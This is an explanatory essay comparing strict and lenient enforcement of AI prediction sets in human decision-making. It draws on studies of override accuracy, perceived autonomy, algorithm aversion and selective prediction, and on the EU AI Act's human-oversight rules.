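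The workers did better with scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score from 11 to 15 that should have been higher, they investigated almost 60% of the cases, compared with about 30% of the other cases in that range. Acting on their own judgement was easier here because they did not need a supervisor's approval to investigate a case when the software had not recommended it. The results also supported their decisions, as more than half of the investigated cases with a score that was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

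Some of this agreement is less impressive than it looks. De-Arteaga and colleagues define an error as a gap between the displayed score and the score the same model should have produced. Workers could look up the correct records in the county's data system, so they could often see the facts that the faulty software had turned into zeros. Such errors are easier to catch than those the model would make about a family even with correct data. The workers also heard the call, which was not an input to the model.

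De-Arteaga and colleagues give two further reasons why the overrides may have worked. The workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the software showed only a number, with no list of inputs that might have discouraged them from opening the records. The researchers could not test either reason because they studied past decisions. They wonder whether people who start the job after the tool arrives will be as good at spotting its mistakes.

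Extra information does not guarantee accurate overrides in public services either. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of bail decisions in Kentucky in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges hear things in court that a risk score leaves out, but that alone would not justify the pattern. They also cite research on sentencing in Maryland, where judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high but follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offenders. A reasonable overall override rate can therefore hide overrides that are much more accurate in one direction, or for one group of people, than another.

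With prediction sets, then, a person's reason for doubting the set matters more than her job title. A doctor who chooses an option outside the set because she has seen that the classifier worked from an incomplete record is in much the same position as the call workers, but a doctor who has only the same scan as the classifier lacks that advantage, however well trained she is.

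## Perceived autonomy when choices are restricted

A restriction can make people more accurate but also make their work worse for them. Researchers can measure part of this effect by asking about perceived autonomy, the extent to which people feel they can make their own decisions in a task. Self-determination theory, an influential account of human motivation, lists autonomy as one of people's basic psychological needs. Research on work design predicts that people who control their decisions find their work more meaningful and therefore stay motivated longer. If this applies to AI decision aids, the accuracy gained from strict enforcement in a short experiment could shrink over years in a job.

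### The drone experiment

Faas and colleagues looked for these effects with their simulated delivery drone. They recruited 280 people through Prolific and kept 274 after exclusions. They presumed that few of them had flown drones or overseen AI systems. Each person watched ten 40-second videos of a drone's flight, alongside readings such as wind speed and battery level. Towards the end of each video, the drone got into trouble and an alarm sounded. Ten seconds later, six possible actions replaced the video: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place. Participants had seven seconds to choose.

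Each participant could choose from one, two, four or all six actions, and that number stayed the same in every round. In the first nine rounds, only one action could save the drone, and participants could always select it. In the tenth round no action worked, because the researchers wanted everyone to experience at least one crash. After each choice, participants explained it in writing and learned whether the drone had survived.

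After rounds 1, 5, 9 and 10, participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Two statements measured perceived autonomy. One was "I can make decisions about how to prevent crashes independently." The other was about being so restricted by the available actions that one could hardly make one's own decisions, and the researchers reversed its score. Two more measured whether participants found the work important and meaningful. One statement, "I have fun performing the task," measured motivation.

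Across the whole experiment, people with one selectable action reported less autonomy than people with two, four or six (p < 0.001 for each comparison). They also found the work less meaningful than people with two or six actions, but the difference from the group with four was not significant. They were faster and more accurate than every other group, which is unsurprising because their only option was always right and they could fail only by exceeding the seven-second limit. Reported motivation was about the same in all four groups.

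The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly from one another in autonomy, meaningfulness, speed or overall accuracy. The large difference was between people who had no choice and people who had some.

Faas and colleagues conclude that the effect on autonomy grew over time. The table gives the average ratings implied by their statistical model.

| Selectable actions | After round 1 | After round 5 | After round 9 | After round 10 |
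|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.31 | 4.10 | 4.17 | 3.85 |
| Two | 4.62 | 5.09 | 4.81 | 4.36 |
| Four | 4.54 | 4.77 | 4.82 | 4.79 |
| Six | 4.76 | 5.05 | 5.05 | 4.79 |

After the first round, the one-action group was less than half a point behind the others, and none of the differences was significant. By the fifth round it was 0.7 to 1.0 points behind. After that, the gap stayed about the same or shrank, except with the four-action group, so most of the growth happened in the first five rounds. The final ratings are hard to compare with the earlier ones because they came straight after a crash that nobody could prevent.

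The gap in meaningfulness between the groups with one and six actions grew more steadily, from about 0.3 points after round 1 to 0.5 after round 5, 0.7 after round 9 and 0.85 after round 10.

People who had no choice still averaged 4.31 for autonomy after the first round, slightly above the middle of the scale. They had watched the video and had to justify each answer in writing, which may have made the decision feel partly their own. One of the two autonomy statements almost describes the restriction placed on this group, so some of the difference in ratings shows only that people noticed it.

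The unchanged motivation could mean that the predicted chain of effects is wrong, or that ten minutes of actual interaction was too short to reveal it. Faas and colleagues favour the second explanation and call for longer studies. One longer study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant and gave feedback on its behaviour. The tutors found the job mostly autonomous, but they disliked its repetitiveness and didn't know whether their feedback made any difference. Nobody restricted their answers, so the study doesn't test strict enforcement, but it suggests that freedom to override an AI system won't make the work feel meaningful if people never see what their overrides achieve.

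### Feeling autonomous and choosing well

Among the 205 people who had at least two actions, each extra point of reported autonomy on the seven-point scale was associated with about five percentage points more accuracy, after adjusting for the round and the number of actions. Faas and colleagues take this as a sign that designing for autonomy could improve performance.

This is only a correlation, and the order of events suggests a different explanation. Participants rated their autonomy after learning whether they had saved the drone, and that result gave them good reason to agree or disagree that they could prevent crashes independently. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by asking about autonomy before giving feedback.

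In the same analysis, people with two actions were an estimated 16 percentage points more accurate than people with six in round 1, 20 points in round 5 and 3 points in round 9. So cutting the choices from six to two may have helped beginners while barely changing how autonomous they felt. But in round 1, people with two actions were still right only about half the time, no better than chance, because the researchers had paired the right action with the mistake that earlier participants made most often.

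Every group except the one with all six actions worked under strict enforcement, so no one could override the AI by choosing a greyed-out action. The experiment therefore shows what people lose when a strict system leaves them one option, but not whether a lenient system would have prevented that loss. In the first experiment by Babbar and colleagues, where people could choose outside the set, those shown conformal sets trusted the classifier more than those shown one label, but trust is a different measure from perceived autonomy.

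The AI was also never wrong when it restricted people. Faas and colleagues chose this so that participants would not lose trust in the recommendations. Someone who handles 100 cases a day with a real strict system at 95% coverage, and later learns the answers, will regularly find that the system kept her from choosing the right one. She would probably resent that more than being denied actions that would have crashed the drone, so the experiment may understate the effect.

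### How often a strict system leaves one option

With an accurate classifier, strict enforcement often leaves experts only one label to choose, the condition that people in the drone experiment disliked. In one task with 20 labels, Cresswell and colleagues built conformal sets that averaged about 1.7 labels. If none were empty, at least 30% must have contained a single label, since the others had at least two. If the longer sets averaged three labels, 65% of all sets would have had only one.

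Once a classifier's top label is right about as often as the target coverage requires, its prediction sets average about one label. Improving the classifier to this point makes strict enforcement more accurate, but it also takes away most of the person's choices. A designer could enlarge the sets by choosing a smaller alpha, but people would then have to tell apart labels that the classifier had already separated well.

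The effect may be milder in practice than in the drone experiment, where the one-action group never had a choice, however easy or hard the situation. Single-option sets mostly occur in cases that are easy for the classifier, and many of these are easy for people too. Someone looking at a clear photograph of a clock loses little if "clock" is her only option.

The restriction matters when the person disagrees with the classifier. If she sees an elephant's trunk and the only label on the screen is "bear", she knows that she has no choice and that she would have chosen a different label. How much a strict system reduces perceived autonomy may therefore depend less on how many prediction sets contain one label than on how many of those labels the person would have rejected. No experiment seems to have varied how often people would reject the only label available.

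### Forecasts that people can adjust slightly

A little control also made a large difference in earlier forecasting experiments. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, studied why people avoid algorithms that they know make mistakes, even when the algorithms predict more accurately than they do. Participants used nine facts about each high-school student to predict the student's percentile on a maths test, and they earned more for more accurate forecasts. They could use a statistical model, which they were told was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

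In the first experiment, 288 people took part at a university laboratory. Only 32% of those who would have to accept the model's forecasts unchanged chose to use it. The share was 76% among people who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could replace any 10 of the model's 20 forecasts.

The second experiment, with 816 online workers, tested smaller adjustments. The share choosing the model was 47% when no adjustment was allowed, 71% with up to 10 percentiles, 71% with up to 5 and 68% with up to 2. Adjusting by 2 percentiles can do little to correct a forecast that is typically off by 17.5, but almost as many people chose the model with that limit as with one five times as large. Those limited to 2 percentiles changed the forecasts by only 1.33 on average.

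These two experiments show which method people chose in advance, not how they felt while using it. The third experiment comes closer to comparing strict and lenient enforcement. Dietvorst and colleagues assigned 818 online workers to one of three methods for making ten forecasts. Half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, which resembles having single-option sets. A quarter could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, which resembles strict enforcement with several options. The rest saw the model's forecast and could enter any number, as under lenient enforcement.

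People rated their satisfaction with the method before learning how accurate they had been. Those who could not adjust the model's forecasts were clearly less satisfied than those allowed limited or unlimited adjustments, and these two groups were about equally satisfied (p = 0.58). In a second round, people chose their own method. Some were offered limited adjustments and others unlimited ones, and those offered limited adjustments made smaller errors. People who chose limited adjustments were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, against 20.3 for those who chose unlimited ones and 24.5 for those who relied only on their own forecasts. The model's unchanged forecasts were off by 18.2.

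This is the closest evidence that a strict rule can satisfy people as well as a lenient one if it leaves them some choice. The limits were also tight. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, a range of 10 percentiles on either side of its prediction contains the student's true rank only about a third of the time.

People can compromise with a model more easily on a number than on a label. Someone who thinks a student ranks 80th when the model predicts 60 can answer 70 and feel that her view has counted. Someone who sees an elephant when the model predicts "bear" has no answer in between. Strict prediction sets may therefore feel harsher than a limit on how far people can adjust a numerical prediction, even when the sets leave several options. Satisfaction with a method also differs from perceived autonomy, since a person may be content with a method that decides most things for her.

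A brief search of research from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measured perceived autonomy under both strict and lenient enforcement. A study could do this by repeating the image-labelling experiment that compared the two rules and adding the two statements from the drone questionnaire, which take a few seconds to rate.

### Control over the help and control over the answer

People can also lack control over when help arrives, even though they can give any answer. In *Design Foundations for AI Assisted Decision-Making* (2021), de Vreede, Raghavan and de Vreede asked 423 students to work out the role and working hours of each of four employees in a logic puzzle, with a chatbot's help. Some could ask the chatbot for more information and choose what kind, while others received everything automatically. Those who could ask reported between 0.3 and 0.9 points more autonomy on a seven-point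 scale.

Faas and colleagues summarise this experiment as showing that people with constant support felt less autonomous but performed better, and they suspect that this group simply received more help. The published results support the claim about autonomy better than the claim about performance, because they don't compare the two groups' accuracy. De Vreede and colleagues fitted a statistical model that links several ratings and outcomes at once. In that model, greater perceived autonomy was associated with lower accuracy (a standardised coefficient of −0.16), but the plain correlation between the two was only 0.03. The model also fitted the data only moderately well. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that autonomy makes people less accurate, and the drone experiment is similarly weak evidence for the opposite effect.

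The students who felt more autonomous were more satisfied with the chatbot, though, and satisfied students were more engaged. In a later study of AI help in problem solving, *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), participants did about equally well and used the AI about as much under two ways of triggering its help, but they experienced the two differently. The study suggests that people may keep a sense of autonomy when help arrives automatically, if it is well timed and follows settings they have chosen. People might likewise mind a strict rule for prediction sets less if they had set its alpha themselves, but no one seems to have tested this.

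Forced help annoyed some participants in a study reported in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025). Participants answered 60 multiple-choice maths questions and could hand any question over to an AI system or a simulated human helper. In the main version, they then had to accept the answer. Participants in one group who got a question wrong on their own also had to hand over their next question on that topic.

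In comments at the end, one person disliked being "forced to use a human/AI agent in some cases", and another complained of having to hand over questions despite knowing the answer. The researchers selected these comments and don't report how common the feeling was. They asked no standard questions about autonomy.

The scoring makes the complaint easy to understand. On elementary questions, people working alone were right about 80% of the time and earned 10 points for a right answer, so attempting a question was worth about 8 points on average. Handing it to the AI earned 7 points if the AI was right and lost 3 if it was wrong. The AI was right on 62% of these questions, so handing one over was worth about 3.2 points. Handing it to the human helper was worth about 1 point after that option's own deductions. A participant who got one easy question wrong therefore had to give up most of the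 expected points on the next one. People in this position may have resented losing points as much as losing control.

Other participants gave up control willingly. One usually handed over questions on obscure topics without trying them, and another handed over any question that would take time. People's wish for control may thus vary from case to case, and strict enforcement may bother them most on the cases they find easy.

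Bhatt and colleagues also ran versions in which people could change the answer after handing a question over to the AI, which is closer to lenient enforcement. Among people who received no advice on when to hand over, accuracy was 61.6% when they could change the answer and 58.1% when they could not. In the group that had to hand over questions after mistakes, the figures were 66.3% and 65.2%. With 20 people in each group and standard errors of about three percentage points, these differences could easily be due to chance. But they fit the idea that overriding helps more when the AI is weak, since this AI answered only 52% of the questions correctly overall, less than people working alone.

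### Working around the restriction

People who can't override a decision may try to change it indirectly. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, studied a large bank whose loan consultants had once used a tool with recommendations they could change or ignore. In 2017, the bank switched to an AI system that fully automated these decisions, approving or refusing loans of up to $100,000 and setting the terms. The bank blamed high default rates on the consultants' inconsistent and subjective judgements.

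The consultants could no longer alter or overrule the system's decision, but they still had to enter the customer's data and announce the decision. According to the University of Passau, they also had to justify it plausibly to the customer. They could not see how the system had reached it. The researchers interviewed 53 of the bank's employees and managers, and 11 people at the company that supplied the system. That company's former chief executive imagined the consultants asking, "What is actually the sense of my being here?"

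Faas and colleagues report from this study that loan officers began to manipulate the data they entered so they could influence the system's decisions and regain some autonomy. The bank's system is stricter than a prediction set with several options because it produced one decision, which the consultant could only pass on. It corresponds to a strict system whose prediction sets always contain one option.

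The same workaround is possible wherever the person who must choose from the set also supplies the information used to generate it. An image labeller can't do this because the photograph is fixed. But if the set leaves out the diagnosis a doctor favours, she might exaggerate one of the symptoms she enters until that diagnosis appears. Her final answer then lies inside the set, so her override is recorded as adherence.

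In the invented example of 1,000 cases at 95% coverage, 63 overrides caused the lenient system to produce about 20 fewer right answers than the strict one. If people under strict enforcement altered their inputs to make the same 63 choices, the strict system would lose this advantage, but the designer would see perfect adherence and have no list of disputed cases to review.

A doctor who edits symptoms to obtain a particular prediction set undermines the coverage guarantee, because her cases no longer resemble the calibration cases. If the designer later recalibrates on the edited records, the new threshold will reflect the false symptoms. The edits may also mislead the next person who reads the patient's file. An override leaves the inputs intact and shows where the doctor's judgment differed from the classifier's output.

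Nobody has published a count of how often people change inputs to get around prediction sets, and the loan study covers one bank with an unusually complete restriction. People who have several reasonable options may rarely do so. But the risk is a reason to compare strict and lenient systems in workplaces where staff control the inputs, as well as in experiments where they don't.

### Token choices

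Faas and colleagues find their result encouraging for safety-critical work. If people feel nearly as autonomous with two options as with six, a designer may be able to remove the bad options without harming motivation. They also note that if any choice is enough to keep people content, an employer could abuse this by offering pseudo-choices or letting people change the system in ways that hardly matter.

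Dietvorst and colleagues provide the best evidence that this could work. Allowing changes of 2 percentiles raised the share of people who chose the model by about 20 percentage points, although such changes could barely affect the outcome. They favour allowing small adjustments because people who accept a good model make better forecasts than people who reject it. Their participants knew the exact limit on their adjustments and could decline the model altogether, so nobody misled them about how much control they had.

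A designer who worries about single-option sets could easily create a token choice by adding a second label that is almost never right, so that someone looking at a clock must choose between "clock" and "elephant". Hardly anyone would pick "elephant", so accuracy would barely change. But the person would have no more real influence than before, and the longer list would falsely suggest that the classifier was unsure. The person might learn to ignore set length, which is one of the few clues in a set about how much to trust it.

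The drone experiment doesn't show that adding an obviously useless alternative would preserve perceived autonomy. Its two-action group chose between the right action and the most tempting mistake, and often got it wrong, so the choice was real and had consequences. People offered a useless alternative might notice that they have no real choice, especially after a few dozen cases.

A person with only a token choice may also take the blame for results she could not affect. After the final crash, Faas and colleagues asked participants how responsible they felt and how much they blamed themselves or the system, but left those answers out of the paper. They published the data, so other researchers could check whether participants who could select only one action blamed themselves less than those who could select from six.

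Questionnaires are a poor safeguard against token choices, because a token choice succeeds when people report that they feel autonomous. Calibration examples are a better test, because researchers can use them to measure how often a set's extra label is the true answer. If it is the true answer in one case in a thousand, the choice is a token one, even if people say they feel free.

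## Designs between full enforcement and free choice

A designer can keep most of the restriction and lift it only under certain conditions. By the break-even condition, this beats strict enforcement only if people gain more right answers by leaving sets that omit the right answer, (1 − c) × o_out × s, than they lose by leaving sets that contain it, c × o_in × p. Each intermediate rule changes one or two of these terms. The invented example of 1,000 cases at 95% coverage, where the strict system gets 874 right and the lenient one 854, gives a baseline for judging these rules.

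### Returning the full choice when the set is empty

When the prediction set is empty, the person can choose from all the labels. The rule applies automatically, and the person can never choose outside a non-empty set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez point out that the designer could instead offer another list when the set is empty, such as the classifier's top five labels.

The rule reduces the number of bad sets that people could usefully override. If e is the share of cases with an empty set, the left side of the break-even condition becomes (1 − c − e) × o_out × s. At 80% coverage in the example, the lenient system got 31 more cases right than the strict one because people could choose outside the 200 bad sets. If 150 of those sets are empty, both systems give people a free choice there, and only 50 bad sets remain. Overrides then gain 15 right answers and lose 29, so the strict system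 gets 14 more cases right.

The experiment with 2,751 people cannot show how much the rule helps, because both groups had it. When an image gets an empty set, the rule returns the full menu, so people get no help from the classifier even though its top label is right for some of these images.

### An emergency switch-off

Straitouri and colleagues accept that experts might need to switch a strict system off "in extreme circumstances", but they do not define those circumstances or test a switch. The expert decides when to use the switch and can then give any answer. Its effect depends on whether it applies to one case or to every case until the expert turns the system back on.

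A switch that turns the system off for one case works like an override, but one that turns it off for a whole session also removes the help on every later case. Suppose people are right 76% of the time alone, as in the image experiment, and pick the true answer 92% of the time when the set contains it. At 95% coverage, turning the system off for 100 cases loses about 11 right answers. But if a faulty camera cuts coverage to 60%, people using the strict system get only 55 of 100 right, and turning it off gains about 21.

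With these numbers, users do better switching off the restriction once coverage falls below about 83%. A user would struggle to notice such a drop, because she would have to distinguish 17 bad sets in 100 from the usual 5, often without learning the true answers. The designer could instead check each set once the true answer is known, and lift the restriction when misses become too common. Users would still need a switch for faults that are obvious at once, such as a photograph of the wrong patient.

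### Overrides that cost something

Another design lets people leave the set at any time if they first write a reason, wait, or get a second person's approval. This requirement lowers both o_in and o_out, and it makes overriding worthwhile only if it deters harmful overrides more than helpful ones.

In the example, people override 4% of good sets and 50% of bad ones. If having to write a reason halves both rates, the system still gets about 10 fewer cases right than the strict one, down from about 20. If the requirement instead cuts overrides to 1% of good sets but only to 35% of bad ones, people lose about 9 right answers and gain 10 or 11, so the system gets slightly more cases right than the strict one.

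Requiring a written reason could have this selective effect, because someone who has seen a trunk can write "trunk", while someone with a vague hunch has little to write. It also leaves a record that the designer can review. But busy people may learn to type anything the form accepts.

A delay applies to every override, so it can hold up necessary ones as well as careless ones, as the hospital studies of blocking alerts suggest. Researchers have also proposed slowing people down to make them think harder about AI advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, mention earlier work suggesting that such measures may reduce over-reliance only in people with enough expertise in the task.

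A second person can bring new information, which a text box or a timer cannot. Suppose a reviewer approves nine in ten of the overrides that would rescue a right answer and three in ten of those that would lose one. The system then gets about three more cases right than the strict system, but the reviewer has to check 63 overrides. That may be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis but hardly for a photograph of a clock. A reviewer who sees only the same blurred image may make the same mistake. In Allegheny County, call workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory mark, yet they still rejected about a third of the correct marks.

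### Enforcing or showing output only where it is reliable

One design enforces the sets only on the kinds of case where measured coverage is high. Suppose the 1,000 cases consist of 800 clear photographs with 99% coverage and 200 blurred ones with 79%, so average coverage is still 95%. If people override at the same rates as before, letting them leave the set on clear photographs loses about 29 right answers and gains 2. On blurred photographs, it loses about 6 and gains about 13. Enforcing the sets only on clear photographs therefore gives about 881 right answers, 7 more than enforcing them everywhere.

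The software has to recognise the kind of case before anyone knows the answer, and the designer has to measure coverage for each kind. A coverage estimate of 79% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points if it comes from 200 labelled blurred photographs, but about 15 if it comes from 30, which is too wide to base a rule on. The designer could instead calibrate the blurred photographs separately to bring their coverage up to 95%, but the prediction sets for these photographs would be longer and p would fall.

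Selective prediction, a related method, hides AI output that is likely to mislead and asks the person to decide alone. This protects people who would otherwise stick to a misleading prediction set, as most did in the experiment by Babbar and colleagues. Most simulations of selective prediction assume that people who know the AI has withheld its output will decide as they would without AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption on 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients.

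The clinicians read the records of patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortage of breath. They judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient could have any combination. An AI model scored each condition from 0 to 100. It made 135 predictions across 45 patients, and 75% were right. The researchers, who knew the diagnoses, picked out 28 predictions, of which only 10% were right.

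Each clinician first assessed three patients without AI and then six with it. Of the 259 clinicians, 125 saw every prediction, and the other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of unreliable predictions. The table gives the results for the 28 conditions where the model was unreliable.

| What clinicians saw | Right diagnoses | Diagnosed an absent condition | Missed a present condition |
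|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 27% | 39% |
| The unreliable prediction | 56% | 43% | 44% |
| A message that the model defers | 64% | 21% | 46% |

Hiding the bad predictions brought accuracy almost back to its level without AI, but the mistakes changed. Clinicians who saw the message missed more conditions than they had without AI, although this difference was not statistically significant. They also left out 35% more of the treatments patients needed, which was a significant difference. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though everyone had to confirm beforehand that they understood the message. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the model deferred.

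Two features of the study limit what designers can learn from it. A real system would not know which predictions were wrong, so it would hide some good ones and show some bad ones more often than this one did. The three patients without AI also always came first, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the change. The result still matters for any rule that lifts a restriction and tells people so. A doctor who sees "no reliable suggestions" above a full menu may choose differently from one who has never had the software, so doctors' accuracy without AI is only a rough guide to their accuracy when the restriction is lifted.

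### Asking the person first

Another design, from *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), reverses the order. The person names some candidate answers, and the AI then removes unlikely ones and adds likely ones she missed. The AI uses one threshold for the answers she proposed and another for the rest.

For the noisy photograph in the first example, the conformal scores were 0.54 for bear, 0.73 for dog, 0.86 for cat and 0.94 for elephant. Suppose an expert thinks she sees a trunk and proposes elephant and bear. With a threshold of 0.95 for her candidates and 0.60 for other labels, both stay in the set and the software adds no others. An ordinary conformal set at an alpha of 0.2 would have left out elephant.

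The designer sets the thresholds to meet two requirements. The first limits what Noorani and colleagues call counterfactual harm. If the person's candidates include the true answer, the AI may remove it in only a small share of cases, such as 5%. The second, complementarity, requires the AI to add the true answer in a chosen share of the cases where the person missed it, such as 70%. To calibrate the thresholds, the designer sorts the labelled examples by whether the person's candidates contained the true answer, then applies the usual conformal method to each group with its own error rate. Noorani and colleagues prove that if the AI's probabilities were exactly right, a rule of this form would meet both requirements with the smallest average set size.

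They tested it on photographs from the image collection used in the strict and lenient experiment. At the highest noise level, sets of two human-proposed labels contained the true label 80% of the time. After the AI's changes, the sets contained it 90% of the time and averaged 1.49 labels. This fits the two requirements, since 80% × 0.95 + 20% × 0.70 is 90%. The published table lists the 0.70 as the tolerated miss rate, but the coverage matches only if it is the recovery rate. The classifier alone needed an average of 1.65 labels for about the same coverage.

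No one answered from these sets, so the test measured their coverage and length but not human accuracy. The human candidates for each image were the labels that several people, about seven on average, had chosen most often. One person's two candidates would probably contain the true answer less often.

If people had to answer from such sets, strict enforcement should do less harm. Overriding the set usually helps only if the person already has the right answer in mind, and the AI rarely removes an answer the person has proposed. With the figures above, it removes the true answer in about 4% of all cases. In another 6%, the final set lacks the true answer because neither the person nor the AI came up with it, so freedom to leave the set would seldom help. The design therefore lowers the left side of the break-even condition, which provides most of the case for leniency.

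People may list extra candidates once they notice that the software protects what they propose. Noorani and colleagues also provide a version that adjusts the thresholds after each true answer is known. If the software removes a right candidate, its threshold rises by η × (1 − ε), where ε is the allowed error rate and η is a step size the designer chooses. If it keeps one, the threshold falls by η × ε. With an η of 0.1 and an ε of 5%, the threshold rises by 0.095 or falls by 0.005, so one error offsets 19 successes.

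A follow-up, *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026), gives some evidence from people. In its experiment, 50 Prolific participants each counted shapes in 20 crowded pictures. They saw each picture for one second and guessed a range of three consecutive numbers. An AI model that had seen a noisy copy of the picture replied with a set. Participants then looked again for half a second and revised their range, and the AI replied once more. Participants chose the final answer themselves, so this was lenient enforcement.

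In one version of the system, participants whose first range contained the right number dropped that number 5.1% of the time when the AI included it and 35.3% of the time when the AI left it out. In another version, participants who had missed the right number ended up with it in 35.8% of cases when the AI included it and in 6.4% when it did not. Participants thus often kept a right answer that the AI had omitted, which a strict rule would have prevented. The AI probably made its mistakes on the harder pictures, where people would have wavered anyway. However, the researchers assigned participants to versions at random, and those whose AI could leave out right answers more often did abandon more of them.

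### Whether the EU AI Act permits a strict system

European Union law may rule out some of these designs, however accurate they are. The AI Act has stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include some tools for recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. A website for labelling animal photographs would not normally count as high-risk, but a diagnostic aid might.

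The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the relevant rule, on human oversight, as amended to July 2026. Providers must supply a high-risk system so that the people assigned to oversee it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". These include deciding "in any particular situation" not to use the system or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and interrupting the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

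Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

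A strict system that the person cannot switch off is hard to reconcile with the text, because the prediction set is the system's output and the person cannot disregard it. The case is more arguable if the person can switch the system off.

On a permissive reading, the switch satisfies the clause on overriding because it lets a person decide not to use the system and then give any answer. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" also leaves room for a restriction that demonstrably prevents mistakes. The right to override belongs to the people assigned to oversee the system, who need not be the people answering from the set, so a hospital could restrict junior doctors and let a senior doctor override.

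A stricter reading starts from the words "in any particular situation". A switch reserved for extreme circumstances is not available in an ordinary case where the doctor thinks the set is wrong. The Act also lists the stop button separately from the power to override, which suggests that one does not replace the other. Article 14 warns about over-reliance particularly for systems that advise people on their decisions, so it would be odd if someone else could override the system but the person making the decision could not.

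The stricter reading seems to fit the text better for a switch limited to emergencies. A switch that works for a single case, at once and without permission, would probably satisfy both readings, but it would differ little from a lenient system, adding only an extra click. Requiring a written reason fits the text more easily than requiring approval, since a person who needs permission cannot decide alone. The only two-person rule in Article 14 makes it harder to accept the AI's output, not to reject it. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

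The Act provides for Commission guidelines on applying its requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and those guidelines may settle the point. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has also produced a guideline on human oversight, based on the Act's 2024 text.

### A pilot test for choosing a rule

The rates in the break-even condition vary so much between tasks and people that a designer should measure them before choosing a rule. A pilot can use past cases with known answers, so that a forced error harms no one. These cases should resemble the ones users will meet and should exclude any used for calibration.

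The designer assigns users at random to a strict or a lenient group and shows both groups the same cases with the same sets. For each answer from the lenient group, she records whether the set contained the true answer, whether the user chose an answer outside the set, and whether the user's answer was right. The strict group's answers to the same cases show how many of the harmful overrides replaced an answer that would have been right.

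The designer should choose between the rules by comparing the two groups' accuracy. She can use the override counts to explain the difference and decide what to change. She needs roughly 4,700 answers per group to detect a gap of two percentage points, like the one in the 1,000-case example, and about 800 to detect a five-point gap. These numbers assume independent answers, so she needs more if each person gives many answers.

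She should also run the comparison separately for each group of users. In the clinician study, the unreliable predictions lowered physicians' accuracy by 6 percentage points and that of nurse practitioners and physician assistants by 21. The study had too few people to test that difference, and the nurse practitioners and physician assistants had started from a higher accuracy, so chance may explain part of it. She can plan a pilot with enough people in each group to test the difference.

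In this invented pilot, trainees see only a photograph of a skin condition, while specialists have also examined the patient. Each group gives 2,000 answers under each rule, using prediction sets with 90% coverage.

| | Trainees | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Good sets overridden, of 1,800 | 180 | 54 |
| Right answers lost as a result | 126 | 40 |
| Bad sets overridden, of 200 | 60 | 150 |
| Right answers rescued as a result | 24 | 130 |
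| Right under strict enforcement | 1,530 (76.5%) | 1,656 (82.8%) |
| Right under lenient enforcement | 1,428 (71.4%) | 1,746 (87.3%) |
| Better rule | Strict | Lenient |

Trainees lose 126 right answers by choosing outside sets that contain the right answer and gain 24 by choosing outside sets that miss it, so the strict rule gets 102 more of their cases right. Specialists lose 40 and gain 130 in the same ways, so the lenient rule gets 90 more of theirs right. A designer who pooled the two groups would have found strict enforcement ahead by 12 right answers in 4,000 and might have concluded that the choice of rule makes no difference.

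The override records can also help the designer choose an intermediate rule. If most of the trainees' 24 rescues involve one condition that the sets often omit, she could lift the restriction for similar cases. If the specialists' 40 losses come mostly from quick answers, she could ask for a written reason for each override. Either change should be tested with its own group in a second round, because people may behave differently when the software notifies them that it has lifted a restriction. The pilot can also include the two autonomy statements from the drone study.

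The designer should repeat the pilot when the classifier changes. She should also repeat it after users have worked with the system for some months, because the first results come from people who have not yet learned when the sets fail.
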